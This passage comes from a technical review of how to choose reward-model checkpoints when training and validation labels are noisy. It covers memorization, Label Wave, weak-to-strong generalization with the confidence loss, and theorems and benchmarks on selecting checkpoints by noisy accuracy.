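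Their training curves show that with entirely random ratings, the model's fit to its own training labels barely improved over the five epochs. HelpSteer2 has fewer than 9,000 training comparisons, so a model of this size surely had the capacity to memorize them, but five epochs at the chosen learning rate weren't enough. The clean runs did involve some memorization. In a related test, a model trained for five epochs on the original ratings predicted the exact level for 60.2% of the training comparisons but only 29.7% of the test comparisons.

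*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a series of checkpoints, which is closer to the decision a team has to make when choosing one. The paper tests a generative reward model, which reads two responses and writes a verdict on which is better. Jian, Ruan and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels and measured the model's accuracy on RewardBench every 32 steps.

| Labels flipped | Step 0 | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 96 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
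|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the model learned more slowly and was 2.1 points behind at step 64, but it caught up by the end, and its final checkpoint was its best. Stopping this run early for fear of memorization would have produced a worse model. The collapse at 50% isn't evidence of memorization either, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which response is better. It does show how quickly bad labels can undo a pretrained model's existing ability, here in 32 steps.

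This model was trained by reinforcement learning, generating verdicts and getting a reward for those that agreed with the label, so the result may not hold for the Bradley-Terry loss. Jian and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models on flipped labels. Their best score during training fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose to 20%, and at 50% these models too dropped to chance.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller model, Gemma-2B, for two epochs on 40,000 comparisons with 10% to 40% label noise. It compared the plain Bradley-Terry model with its own variant, which builds each score from a small number of active features. At 40% noise, the plain model lost a lot of accuracy, while the variant did up to 16.7% better and came close to plain models trained with only 10% to 20% noise.

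A model trained on noisy labels can be less accurate than one trained on clean labels without having memorized any wrong ones. Flipping a share ρ of the labels multiplies the average evidence in each label by 1 − 2ρ, and a rough statistical rule is that a learner then needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels to detect a faint pattern. This is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%. By this rule, 40,000 comparisons with 40% noise carry about as much information as 1,600 clean ones. Choosing an earlier checkpoint can avoid memorization, but it can't restore the missing information. To tell the two problems apart, an experimenter has to track target accuracy through the run and see whether it peaks and then declines, as it would with memorization, or levels off at a lower value.

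These results suggest that scattered errors rarely make the final checkpoint a bad choice in a run of one or two epochs on a large dataset. The risk is greater with small datasets and many epochs, where the model sees each wrong label repeatedly.

### Stopping at the noise rate

Song and colleagues proposed a stopping rule that requires an estimate of the noise rate but no held-out labels. If 20% of the training labels are wrong, training stops when the model's predictions differ from 20% of the labels. A network that learns all the right labels before any of the wrong ones will have fitted exactly the right ones at that point.

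They judge stopping points by memorization precision, the share of memorized labels that are right, and memorization recall, the share of right labels that are memorized. They count a label as memorized if it matches the network's most frequent prediction over the last ten epochs, so the term here includes labels that the network got by learning a real pattern. Early in training, precision is high and recall is low. They take the best stopping point to be where the two curves cross.

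Whichever labels the network has fitted, precision and recall are equal when it has fitted as many labels as there are right ones, because they then have the same denominator. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the network has fitted 8,000. If 7,600 of those are right and 400 are wrong, precision and recall are both 95%. The rule finds this crossing point almost by definition, but it can't ensure that the network has fitted no wrong labels by then.

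On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 40% noise, Song and colleagues found that the rule generally did worse than choosing the stopping point with 1,000 correctly labeled validation images. They attribute this to the network fitting some wrong labels before it has learned all the right ones, and suggest stopping a little earlier. Their scores are for a two-part method that, after stopping, continues training only on the labels the network had fitted by then, so the scores don't measure the stopped checkpoint by itself.

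The rule looks like a poor fit for reward models. Suppose a model picks the better response in 75% of new comparisons and 20% of labels have been flipped at random. It will match 65% of new labels (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). To match 80% of its training labels, as the rule requires, it has to memorize many of them. On a hard task, the rule therefore requires the memorization it was meant to prevent. The noise rate is also seldom known precisely enough to apply the rule. For HH-RLHF, plausible estimates run from 15% to 35%, so training could stop at any training accuracy from 65% to 85%.

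### Watching for changed predictions

Yuan and colleagues developed a method called Label Wave that needs neither held-out labels nor a noise rate. It relies on their observation that a network's predictions on its own training set become steadier while it learns shared patterns and less steady when it starts to fit wrong labels. The procedure is as follows:

1. After each epoch, record the model's predicted label for every training item.
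2. Count the items whose prediction differs from the one in the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth it.
4. If the average is the lowest so far, save a checkpoint.
5. Stop when the average has failed to reach a new low a set number of times, and return the saved checkpoint.

This method is early stopping with patience, but it tracks the number of changed predictions instead of validation loss. The count doesn't use the recorded labels. In the researchers' tests, the count averaged over three epochs correlated best with test accuracy, at −0.96, compared with −0.86 for the unsmoothed count.

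Label Wave was tested on several image networks and datasets. The labels had either 10% to 80% symmetric or instance-dependent noise, or errors made by real annotators. The chosen checkpoint's accuracy was nearly always within one percentage point of the best in the run. Two of the printed results can't be right, because the chosen checkpoint has a higher accuracy than the supposed best one, but the other results are consistent enough that this hardly affects the conclusion.

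Label Wave also beat selection on noisy held-out labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, it returned a checkpoint with 81.6% test accuracy, compared with 78.9% when the researchers held out 20% of the training data for validation. Most of that gap seems to come from Label Wave having more data to train on, since even the best checkpoint trained on the remaining 80% of the data reached only about 80% test accuracy. A team with 100,000 comparisons can hold out 2,000 and lose only 2% of its training data, so it would gain much less from Label Wave. There is some evidence that Label Wave's signal is also better, because it ranked the checkpoints more accurately when Yuan and colleagues gave both methods the same subset of images.

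The method fails when there is no period in which wrong labels disrupt the model. Yuan and colleagues say that it does not apply when there is little or no label noise, and that it may miss the right stopping point when the training method strongly resists fitting wrong labels. Test error often keeps falling in those cases, and they note that early stopping may then be unnecessary. But a team that doesn't know how noisy its labels are can't be sure whether this applies to it. If the count of changed predictions dips by chance and then rises, the method could end training too soon.

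Reward models raise two further difficulties. Yuan and colleagues tested only one text dataset, a collection of news articles, and used a small network on top of pretrained word representations rather than a pretrained language model. Also, a two-epoch run yields only one count of changed predictions if the software compares whole epochs. Comparing more frequent checkpoints would avoid this. For example, the software could score a fixed sample of a few thousand training comparisons at each checkpoint and count how often the model changes which response scores higher.

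The learning rate could then distort the count. Yuan and colleagues kept it constant in their basic experiments, but most language-model runs reduce it towards the end. Smaller updates change fewer predictions, so the count could keep falling and lead to the final checkpoint being chosen even if the model was memorizing errors. A trial run with a constant learning rate would avoid this problem, although its best stopping point might not carry over to the real run. The count also seems unlikely to rise when a model learns an error that most annotators make, since the model would learn it like any other shared pattern.

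## Learning the labelers' systematic errors

A model can reproduce wrong labels without memorizing any of them. If annotators tend to prefer the longer of two answers, a model can learn to predict that the longer answer will be preferred, and this rule also predicts the annotators' choices in comparisons it hasn't seen. Learning the rule lowers both training and held-out loss, so the gap between them doesn't widen as it does with memorization.

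If a model were trained on unlimited labels and never saw the same item twice, it would gain nothing by memorizing, but every update would still move its predictions toward the recorded labels. With enough capacity and training, it would learn to reproduce the annotators' judgments, including their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and conclude that a model could overfit to its labelers' errors in less than one epoch.

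### A small model as the labeler

To see whether a model copies its labelers' mistakes, an experimenter has to know which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, arranged this by using a small language model as the labeler. They fine-tuned this model, the supervisor, on half of a dataset with its original labels, and took its predictions as labels for the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on the original labels, to get a ceiling for what the student could have achieved. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

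PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 65%, PGR is 25%. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, each reduced to a two-way choice, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to more than 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. On the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Burns and colleagues list the poor result for reward models among their open questions.

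Copying the supervisor's mistakes explains at least part of the shortfall. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items, a perfect student agrees with it on exactly 70%. Agreement of 80% would mean the student repeats at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found consistently high agreement on all three kinds of task, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

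### Stopping with and without the right answers

The reward models trained for one epoch. Accuracy typically rose until the end when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but often rose and then fell well before the epoch ended when the student was much larger. The students hadn't seen any comparison twice, so classic memorization can't explain the fall.

Burns and colleagues then measured how much a better choice of checkpoint could raise PGR. For reward modeling, the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the original labels scored about 5 points above the final checkpoint. On the language tasks, which had two epochs of training, the checkpoint chosen this way scored 15 points above the final checkpoint and 10 points above the checkpoint that best matched held-out labels from the supervisor. Using the supervisor's labels to choose when to stop therefore seems to have gained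 about 5 of the possible 15 points on the language tasks.

These gains are measured in points of PGR, and the gains in accuracy are smaller. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points of accuracy apart, 5 points of PGR equal one point of accuracy. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that even some of that gain may be due to chance.

They call stopping on the original labels "cheating" because their experiment simulates a future in which people supervise models on tasks too hard for people to check, so nobody would have correct labels to stop on. The result indicates how much a better stopping rule might achieve, but they don't recommend the method. Most teams today are in an easier position because experts can check at least some of their items, and these teams can legitimately stop on trusted labels if they can afford them.

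A team that trains and validates on labels from the same annotators is in the position of the student that stops on its supervisor's labels, not the one that follows the "cheating" rule. In the ChatGPT experiment, the original labels were themselves human choices, so any mistake that ChatGPT's labelers shared counted as a right answer. For a team in that position, the most relevant number in the study is probably the 10 points of PGR lost on the language tasks by stopping on the supervisor's labels.

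### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also changed the training loss so that a student could disagree with its supervisor. Let w be the supervisor's probability for an answer, p the student's probability, and h the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1. The confidence loss is

loss = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, h)

where CE is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the target. This is the same as training the student toward the mixed target (1 − α)w + αh. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

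Suppose the supervisor gives a prompt a 10% probability of being unsafe, and the student leans toward "unsafe". At the start of training, the target is 0.10, which pulls the student toward "safe". Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, and the student can keep answering "unsafe".

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than the plain loss. Students trained with the confidence loss copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as intended. The choice of checkpoint also mattered less. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, using the original labels to decide when to stop training beat using the supervisor's labels by 15 points of PGR under the plain loss, but by only about 5 under the confidence loss.

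The loss reinforces whatever the student currently predicts, including any errors it learned while α was still low. The rounding threshold also moves so that half of each batch counts as 1. That suits tasks with balanced answers, but the threshold would need changing for a safety classifier whose training data contain few harmful prompts.

Burns and colleagues got their best results on the ChatGPT reward models by first training the student to generate the responses in the comparison data, good and bad alike, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, and adding the "cheating" stopping rule brought it to 30–40%. A loss designed for noisy labels didn't help much, and neither did dropout or stronger weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting.

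### Larger students copied fewer errors

The study's most encouraging finding is that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate and their training rewarded imitation. Overfitting was still worst when the student was much stronger than the supervisor. These findings are compatible because a large student starts with more knowledge that training on wrong labels can override, so it can copy fewer mistakes than a small student and still fall further below its own best checkpoint.

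Burns and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that stronger reward models will also avoid learning human mistakes. First, language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they get a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong, but none at predicting a smaller model. Second, the pretraining data probably contained human answers to many of the test tasks, which would make it easier for the student to recover the right answer from poor labels.

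They tested an extreme form of the first worry by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so that the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with the plain loss, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. In a simpler test, they trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the labels had the same number of errors distributed at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

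Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for linear models trained on squared error. A student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Two groups of annotators with the same error rate could likewise produce reward models of quite different quality.

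### Later experiments

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with open models. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that strong students also overfit to a weak supervisor's wrong labels in mathematics. Discarding labels that look wrong tends to remove the hard questions, and the student then does badly on them. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions, and it reached a PGR of up to 100% with some models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used 12 pairs of models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks to study whether a student gains more from a supervisor that is less similar to it. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the two models' knowledge complements each other.

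Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the closest replication for reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used models with 1 to 2 billion weights to supervise students with 8 billion, and trained each student for three epochs. The table gives their results on three helpfulness datasets: HelpSteer3, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback.

| Models and dataset | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student, plain loss | PGR, plain loss | PGR, confidence loss |
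|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 32% | −40% |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 99% | 70% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 74.9% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 73% | 42% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 79.2% | 72.7% | −88% | −66% |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 71.1% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 173% | 662% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 77.0% | 77.4% | 76.6% | −89% | −39% |

PGR is close to meaningless when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. With Qwen on HH-RLHF, the two are 0.26 points apart, so a gain of 0.45 points becomes a PGR of 173%. The Llama result on HelpSteer3 has the widest gap and is the easiest to interpret. Its PGR of 32% is well above OpenAI's 10%, but the models were much closer in size than many of OpenAI's pairs, and both had already been instruction-tuned. Adding the confidence loss turned a 1.7-point gain over the supervisor into a 2.1-point deficit. On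 this evidence, the confidence loss's success on the language tasks doesn't carry over reliably to reward models.

Le and colleagues normally kept the final checkpoint. For Llama on HelpSteer3, they also tried early stopping on validation data from the same dataset, which raised the student's lead over its supervisor from 1.7 to 2.5 points. PGR rose from 32% to about 47%, but the accuracy gain is about as large as the variation between training runs. Early stopping had a clearer effect on other datasets, raising the student's lead from 1.5 to 3.8 points on HH-RLHF and from 4.8 to 6.3 on UltraFeedback. The later part of training may have mostly taught the student habits specific to HelpSteer3's labels, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and response styles, which could explain the larger gains instead. With Qwen on HelpSteer3, early stopping still left the student below its supervisor.

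### A theorem about early stopping

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that early stopping can let a student correct its supervisor's mistakes. In the paper's setup, each input contains two signals, each easy or hard, and some random noise. The supervisor is a linear model that can learn only easy signals. It labels nearly all inputs with an easy signal correctly and guesses on those with only hard signals. The student is a small neural network that can learn both kinds.

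The student learns the hard signal from items that also contain an easy one. Suppose annotators can't recognize a wrong drug dosage, but they reject answers that recommend an obviously useless treatment. Their labels on those answers are right, and if the answers often contain wrong dosages too, the student can learn from them what a wrong dosage looks like. It can then use this to judge answers whose only problem is the dosage.

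When training data are plentiful, the theorem guarantees with high probability that at some early point the student answers every training item correctly, including those the supervisor mislabeled, and its error on new items is close to zero. Oh and colleagues simulated what happens later but did not prove it. In their simulation, a student trained on 20,000 labels from a supervisor with 85% accuracy reached nearly 100% on new items, then fell to about the supervisor's level as training continued. Their explanation is similar to the one for memorization, in that the mislabeled hard items dominate the updates once the student has fitted the correct labels.

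With only 2,000 labels, the student fitted its training labels and still ended up better than the supervisor, without early stopping. With 75 labels, it was never much more accurate than the supervisor. Collecting more labels from the same source can therefore make early stopping more important, even though more data normally reduces overfitting. Oh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in altered images of handwritten digits. The student's accuracy rose from 84.6% with 500 labels to 88.5% with 1,500, then fell to 86.6% with 2,500. This is weak support because accuracy varied by up to four points between runs.

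The theorem assumes that the easy signal always points to the right answer, so the supervisor makes errors only because it lacks information. Human labelers also make errors because something misleads them, often a feature that a model can easily detect.

### When the bias comes first

Burns and colleagues trained student models on several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. Students often improved throughout training when the errors were random, but when the labels contained a weak model's natural errors, students often improved for a while and then began to copy those errors. They fitted the errors much faster when these were on the longest prompts. If a model learns the labelers' bias before it learns the intended rule, an early checkpoint will have the bias too, and stopping there can be the wrong decision.

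Suppose the better response is the longer one in half of a set of comparisons and the shorter one in the other half. When the better response is longer, 95% of the labels are right. When it is shorter, either 65% or 35% are right, depending on the annotators. The reward model's score is the sum of a quality feature and a length feature, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero, and one feature is three times as large as the other. The larger feature's weight changes three times as fast when the labels favor both features equally, and each change in that weight has three times the effect on the score, so the feature's contribution grows nine times as fast. The larger feature therefore determines the ranking early in training, but the ranking eventually follows the majority of the labels in each half.

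| Learned first | Right labels when the better response is shorter | Target accuracy, early → late | Noisy accuracy, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 65% | 100% → 100% | 80% → 80% |
| Quality | 35% | 100% → 50% | 65% → 80% |
| Length | 65% | 50% → 100% | 65% → 80% |
| Length | 35% | 50% → 50% | 80% → 80% |

Early stopping helps only in the second row, which resembles OpenAI's results with strong students. In the third row, the model starts out with a crude length bias, and further training removes it because most annotators get even the difficult comparisons right. Stopping early would keep the bias. In the fourth row, no checkpoint is good.

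Real preference data contain cues that a model could learn this quickly. Le and colleagues report that in the harmlessness dataset RAIL, the preferred response is longer in only 34% of pairs. A model that always chose the shorter response could match up to two thirds of the labels without learning anything about harm. The confidence loss might make this worse, because the student may already be confident in the shortcut by the time α is high.

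Noisy accuracy rises from 65% to 80% in both the second and the third row, so it can't show that the best checkpoint is early in one and late in the other. Unlabeled data can't show this either. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the students' predictions are all identical, but a student does better than its supervisor in one case and worse in the other. Without correct labels, any method of telling the cases apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Their proof concerns linear models, but the same difficulty arises whenever two checkpoints disagree, because which one is more accurate depends on the right answers to the items they disagree about. In the length example, those items are the comparisons in which the better response is shorter, so a team that suspects a length bias should use its trusted labels on pairs of one short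 and one long response where the two checkpoints choose differently.

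## When noisy held-out labels rank checkpoints correctly

Accuracy on noisy labels couldn't identify the best checkpoint in the length example, but under other conditions it ranks checkpoints correctly even when 40% of the labels are wrong. Most teams have only noisy labels for choosing a checkpoint, so they need to know what those conditions are and whether human preference labels meet them.

### Errors that strike at random

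The simplest guarantee rests on four premises:

1. Every held-out item has two possible answers, one of them correct.
2. The recorded label is wrong with the same probability e on every item, whether or not the checkpoint gets that item right.
3. e is below one half.
4. The held-out set is large enough that luck doesn't decide the ranking.

Let T be a checkpoint's target accuracy and N its noisy accuracy. The checkpoint can match a recorded label in two ways. Either both are right, which happens on a share T(1 − e) of items, or both are wrong, which happens on a share (1 − T)e. The first premise ensures that two wrong answers are the same answer, and the second allows us to multiply the probabilities. Adding the two shares gives

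N = T(1 − e) + (1 − T)e = e + (1 − 2e)T.

Noisy accuracy rises linearly with T as long as e is below one half. The checkpoint with the highest noisy accuracy therefore also has the highest target accuracy, and a team can find it without knowing e. Noise shrinks a five-point gap in target accuracy to a three-point gap in noisy accuracy at 20% noise and a one-point gap at 40%. At 50%, noisy accuracy no longer depends on target accuracy, and above that the ranking reverses.

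The formula also explains how noisy held-out labels can detect memorization. A model that memorizes wrong labels starts to make mistakes on new items. These mistakes are unrelated to which held-out labels are wrong, so noisy accuracy falls along with target accuracy. The second premise fails if the held-out set contains near-copies of training items with the same wrong labels, because repeating those labels then raises the model's noisy accuracy.

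Toner and Storkey give the version for c possible labels, in which noisy error equals e + (1 − ce/(c − 1)) × target error. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 36% symmetric noise, and plotted its noisy accuracy against its target accuracy after each of about 100 epochs. The points lie almost exactly on the predicted line.

### Error rates that vary between items

Suppose now that the error rate ρ(x) varies from item to item. Let a(x) be 1 if the checkpoint gives the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that it matches the recorded label is 1 − ρ(x) in the first case and ρ(x) in the second, which we can write as ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))·a(x). With ρ̄ for the mean error rate and E for the average over items,

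N = ρ̄ + T − 2E[ρ(x)·a(x)].

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. So E[ρ(x)·a(x)] = ρ̄T + Cov(a, ρ), and

N = ρ̄ + (1 − 2ρ̄)T − 2Cov(a, ρ).

Subtracting one checkpoint from another removes the first term:

N_late − N_early = (1 − 2ρ̄)(T_late − T_early) − 2[Cov(a_late, ρ) − Cov(a_early, ρ)].

The first part is the true gap, shrunk as before. The second part can push the ranking either way. A checkpoint has a negative covariance when it does worse on the items that annotators often mislabel, which is probably typical, since some items are hard for everyone. This doesn't affect the ranking if both checkpoints have the same covariance, but it can if the covariance changes during training, for instance because the model learns the annotators' mistakes.

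In the following example, a tenth of the items mislead labelers, who mislabel 80% of those items and 10% of the ordinary ones. Between the early and late checkpoints, the model improves slightly on the ordinary items but learns the labelers' mistake on the misleading ones.

| Items | Share | Label error rate | Early, target | Late, target | Early, noisy | Late, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
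| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 85% | 87% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| Misleading | 10% | 80% | 70% | 20% | 38.0% | 68.0% |
| All | 100% | 17% | **83.5%** | 80.3% | 74.0% | **78.4%** |

The late checkpoint is actually 3.2 points worse, but it scores 4.4 points better on the noisy labels. In the formula, the true gap contributes −3.2 × 0.66 = −2.1 points, and the fall in covariance from −0.009 to −0.042 adds 6.6 points.

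If different annotators had labeled the held-out items and mislabeled a random 17% of them, noisy accuracy would have ranked the checkpoints correctly, with 72.1% for the early one and 70.0% for the late one. So held-out labels can help select a checkpoint without being more accurate than the training labels, as long as their errors don't follow the same pattern.

The reversal can happen even when the noise is class-preserving. If the error rate on the misleading items were 40% instead of 80%, the late checkpoint would still look better, by 76.0% to 75.6%. This is because an item on which the two checkpoints disagree counts toward the noisy gap with a weight of 1 − 2ρ(x), which is 0.8 when labelers err 10% of the time, 0.2 at 40%, and −0.6 at 80%. A slight gain on items with a weight of 0.8 can therefore outweigh a large loss on items with a weight of 0.2.

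The same weights can also lead to stopping too soon. Suppose further training raises accuracy by ten points on a hard fifth of the items, where 40% of labels are wrong, and lowers it by one point on the rest, where 5% are wrong. Target accuracy rises by 1.2 points, but noisy accuracy falls by 0.3. Class-preserving noise therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Whether the error is stopping too early or too late depends on which items the model is improving on.

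### What the theorems cover

Toner and Storkey's theoretical results consist of five facts about choosing the model with the highest noisy accuracy from a set:

1. If the noise is symmetric and class-preserving, this model also has the highest target accuracy, whatever the models and the data.
2. No other kind of noise gives that guarantee for every set of models and every dataset.
3. Under any class-preserving noise, if the set contains the best possible classifier, that classifier has the highest noisy accuracy.
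4. If the error rate varies between items but errors fall evenly on all the wrong labels, the choice is still right provided that no model's correctness correlates with the error rate. Otherwise, the size of the correlation limits how much accuracy the choice can lose.
5. If the error rate depends only on the correct label, there is a limit on the loss that depends on how unequal the chances of the different wrong labels are.

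The limit in the fifth fact is too loose to be reassuring. In one of the paper's examples, each label has a 40% chance of turning into one particular wrong label, and the best noisy accuracy during training is 50%. The limit then allows the chosen model to be up to 33 percentage points less accurate than the best one. The proof also assumes that every class has the same set of error probabilities, though possibly in a different order. With two labels, that assumption makes the noise symmetric, so the fifth fact adds nothing for preference pairs.

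In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove a result similar to the third fact for class-conditional noise, and present it as a justification for selecting models on noisy validation labels. If a perfect classifier is available, it has the highest possible noisy accuracy, which is 100% minus the overall label error rate. They also show that a classifier close to this maximum must be close to perfect, because its target error is at most the gap between its noisy accuracy and this maximum, divided by the smallest difference between the chance of a right label and the chance of any one wrong label.

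If half the prompts are unsafe, and the moderators pass 20% of unsafe prompts and block 5% of safe ones, the ceiling on noisy accuracy is 87.5%. The probability of a correct label exceeds that of a wrong one by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for unsafe prompts and by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for safe ones. A classifier with a noisy accuracy of 78.5% is 9 points below the ceiling, so its target error is between 9/0.9 = 10 points and 9/0.6 = 15 points.

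That range allows noisy labels to reverse the ranking of two checkpoints. If a later checkpoint catches five percentage points more of the unsafe prompts but wrongly blocks four points more of the safe ones, its target accuracy is half a point higher but its noisy accuracy is 0.3 points lower. The theorem identifies the perfect classifier if there is one, but a team has to rank imperfect checkpoints.

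### Tests on image classifiers

Toner and Storkey constructed a case in which selecting by noisy accuracy fails badly. They took 2,000 artificial items in three classes, gave each label about a 42% chance of being changed to the next class, and fitted decision trees of increasing depth. A correct prediction then matches the recorded label 58% of the time, a prediction of the next class matches it 42% of the time, and a prediction of the remaining class never matches it. Two equally accurate trees can therefore have very different noisy accuracies, depending on which wrong classes they predict. The depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a target accuracy 18 points below the best.

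When they trained a neural network on the same data, noisy and target accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch. This surprised them, since their theory gave little reason to expect it. They then tested "noisy early stopping", their name for ordinary early stopping with noisy accuracy as the selection signal, on ten image datasets and six training losses. They used a patience of ten epochs and ran each combination three times. They compared the method with early stopping on correct labels and with training for the full 100 to 150 epochs.

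Early stopping on noisy held-out labels matched early stopping on clean ones in 93% of the 60 combinations and beat training to the end in 75%. The table shows target accuracy for a few combinations, including some failures.

| Dataset | Training loss | Noise | Noisy stopping | Clean stopping | No stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | Symmetric, 80% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
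| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Cross-entropy | Symmetric, 60% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Class-conditional, 40% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Forward-corrected | Class-conditional, 40% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Backward-corrected | Class-conditional, 40% | 74.9% | 76.9% | 84.8% |
| EMNIST (handwriting) | Squared error | Instance-dependent | 53.9% | 75.1% | 76.3% |

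On CIFAR-10 with class-conditional noise, training to the end beat early stopping on noisy held-out labels by up to ten points. This held for all six losses, including the two that use known error rates to compensate for the noise. Noise in the held-out labels can't be the main cause, because early stopping on clean labels lost by nearly as much. More likely, a patience of ten epochs ended training during a temporary dip.

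Chen and colleagues tested the same kind of noise on CIFAR-10 but trained for the planned number of epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest noisy accuracy. With cross-entropy, that checkpoint had a target accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 79.5% for the last checkpoint. The two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different networks and training recipes, but both results support finishing the run and choosing a checkpoint afterward when a team can.

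The 93% figure also depends on a lenient definition of a match. Toner and Storkey count noisy stopping as matching clean stopping if its average is higher or if the two averages' one-standard-deviation ranges overlap. On EMNIST with squared error, noisy stopping was 21 points worse on average, but it counts as a match because its results varied so much between runs. In most of the other matches, the two averages are within about a point of each other.

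In a further test, Toner and Storkey raised the noise rate step by step. Early stopping on noisy labels gave the same accuracy as stopping on clean labels while the noise was class-preserving. The accuracies diverged as soon as it no longer was, at 33% for one kind of noise on MNIST and 90% for symmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST. The theory doesn't guarantee that class-preserving noise is enough for the two methods to match, but it was for these networks.

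They offer a partial explanation. A classifier with several labels can make several kinds of mistake, and noisy accuracy is misleading if one kind becomes rarer while another becomes more common. In their networks, all kinds were rarest at about the same time. On three classes of digits, for example, the two kinds reached their minimums at epochs 5 and 6.

This explanation doesn't help much with preference pairs, which have only one wrong answer. The danger there is that the model changes which items it gets wrong. Toner and Storkey suggest that their argument extends to error rates that vary between items if the model is more accurate where the labels are more reliable, but they don't give a proof. That condition isn't sufficient, because in the example above with a 40% error rate on misleading items, both checkpoints are more accurate on the ordinary items, yet noisy accuracy is still higher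 for the worse checkpoint.

Artificial noise is also easier to handle than people's mistakes, so results on natural errors are more informative. Chen and colleagues used Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs with natural label errors. They chose one checkpoint using 14,000 correctly labeled images and another using 14,000 noisy ones. The two checkpoints had target accuracies of 69.0% and 69.1%, respectively. This is encouraging, but the last checkpoint reached about 68% in both runs, so even a poor choice would have lowered accuracy only slightly.

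### Medical images with natural errors

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test. It reports three numbers for each training run: the best test accuracy at any epoch, the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest noisy validation accuracy, and the average test accuracy over the last few epochs. The table gives the results for plain cross-entropy training.

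| Dataset | Source of label errors | Best | Chosen on noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | Artificial, symmetric, 50% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| PathMNIST | Artificial, instance-dependent, 50% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| DRTiD (retinas) | Community health workers | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Kaggle DR+ (retinas) | Real-world grading | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
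| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Software that reads radiology reports | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

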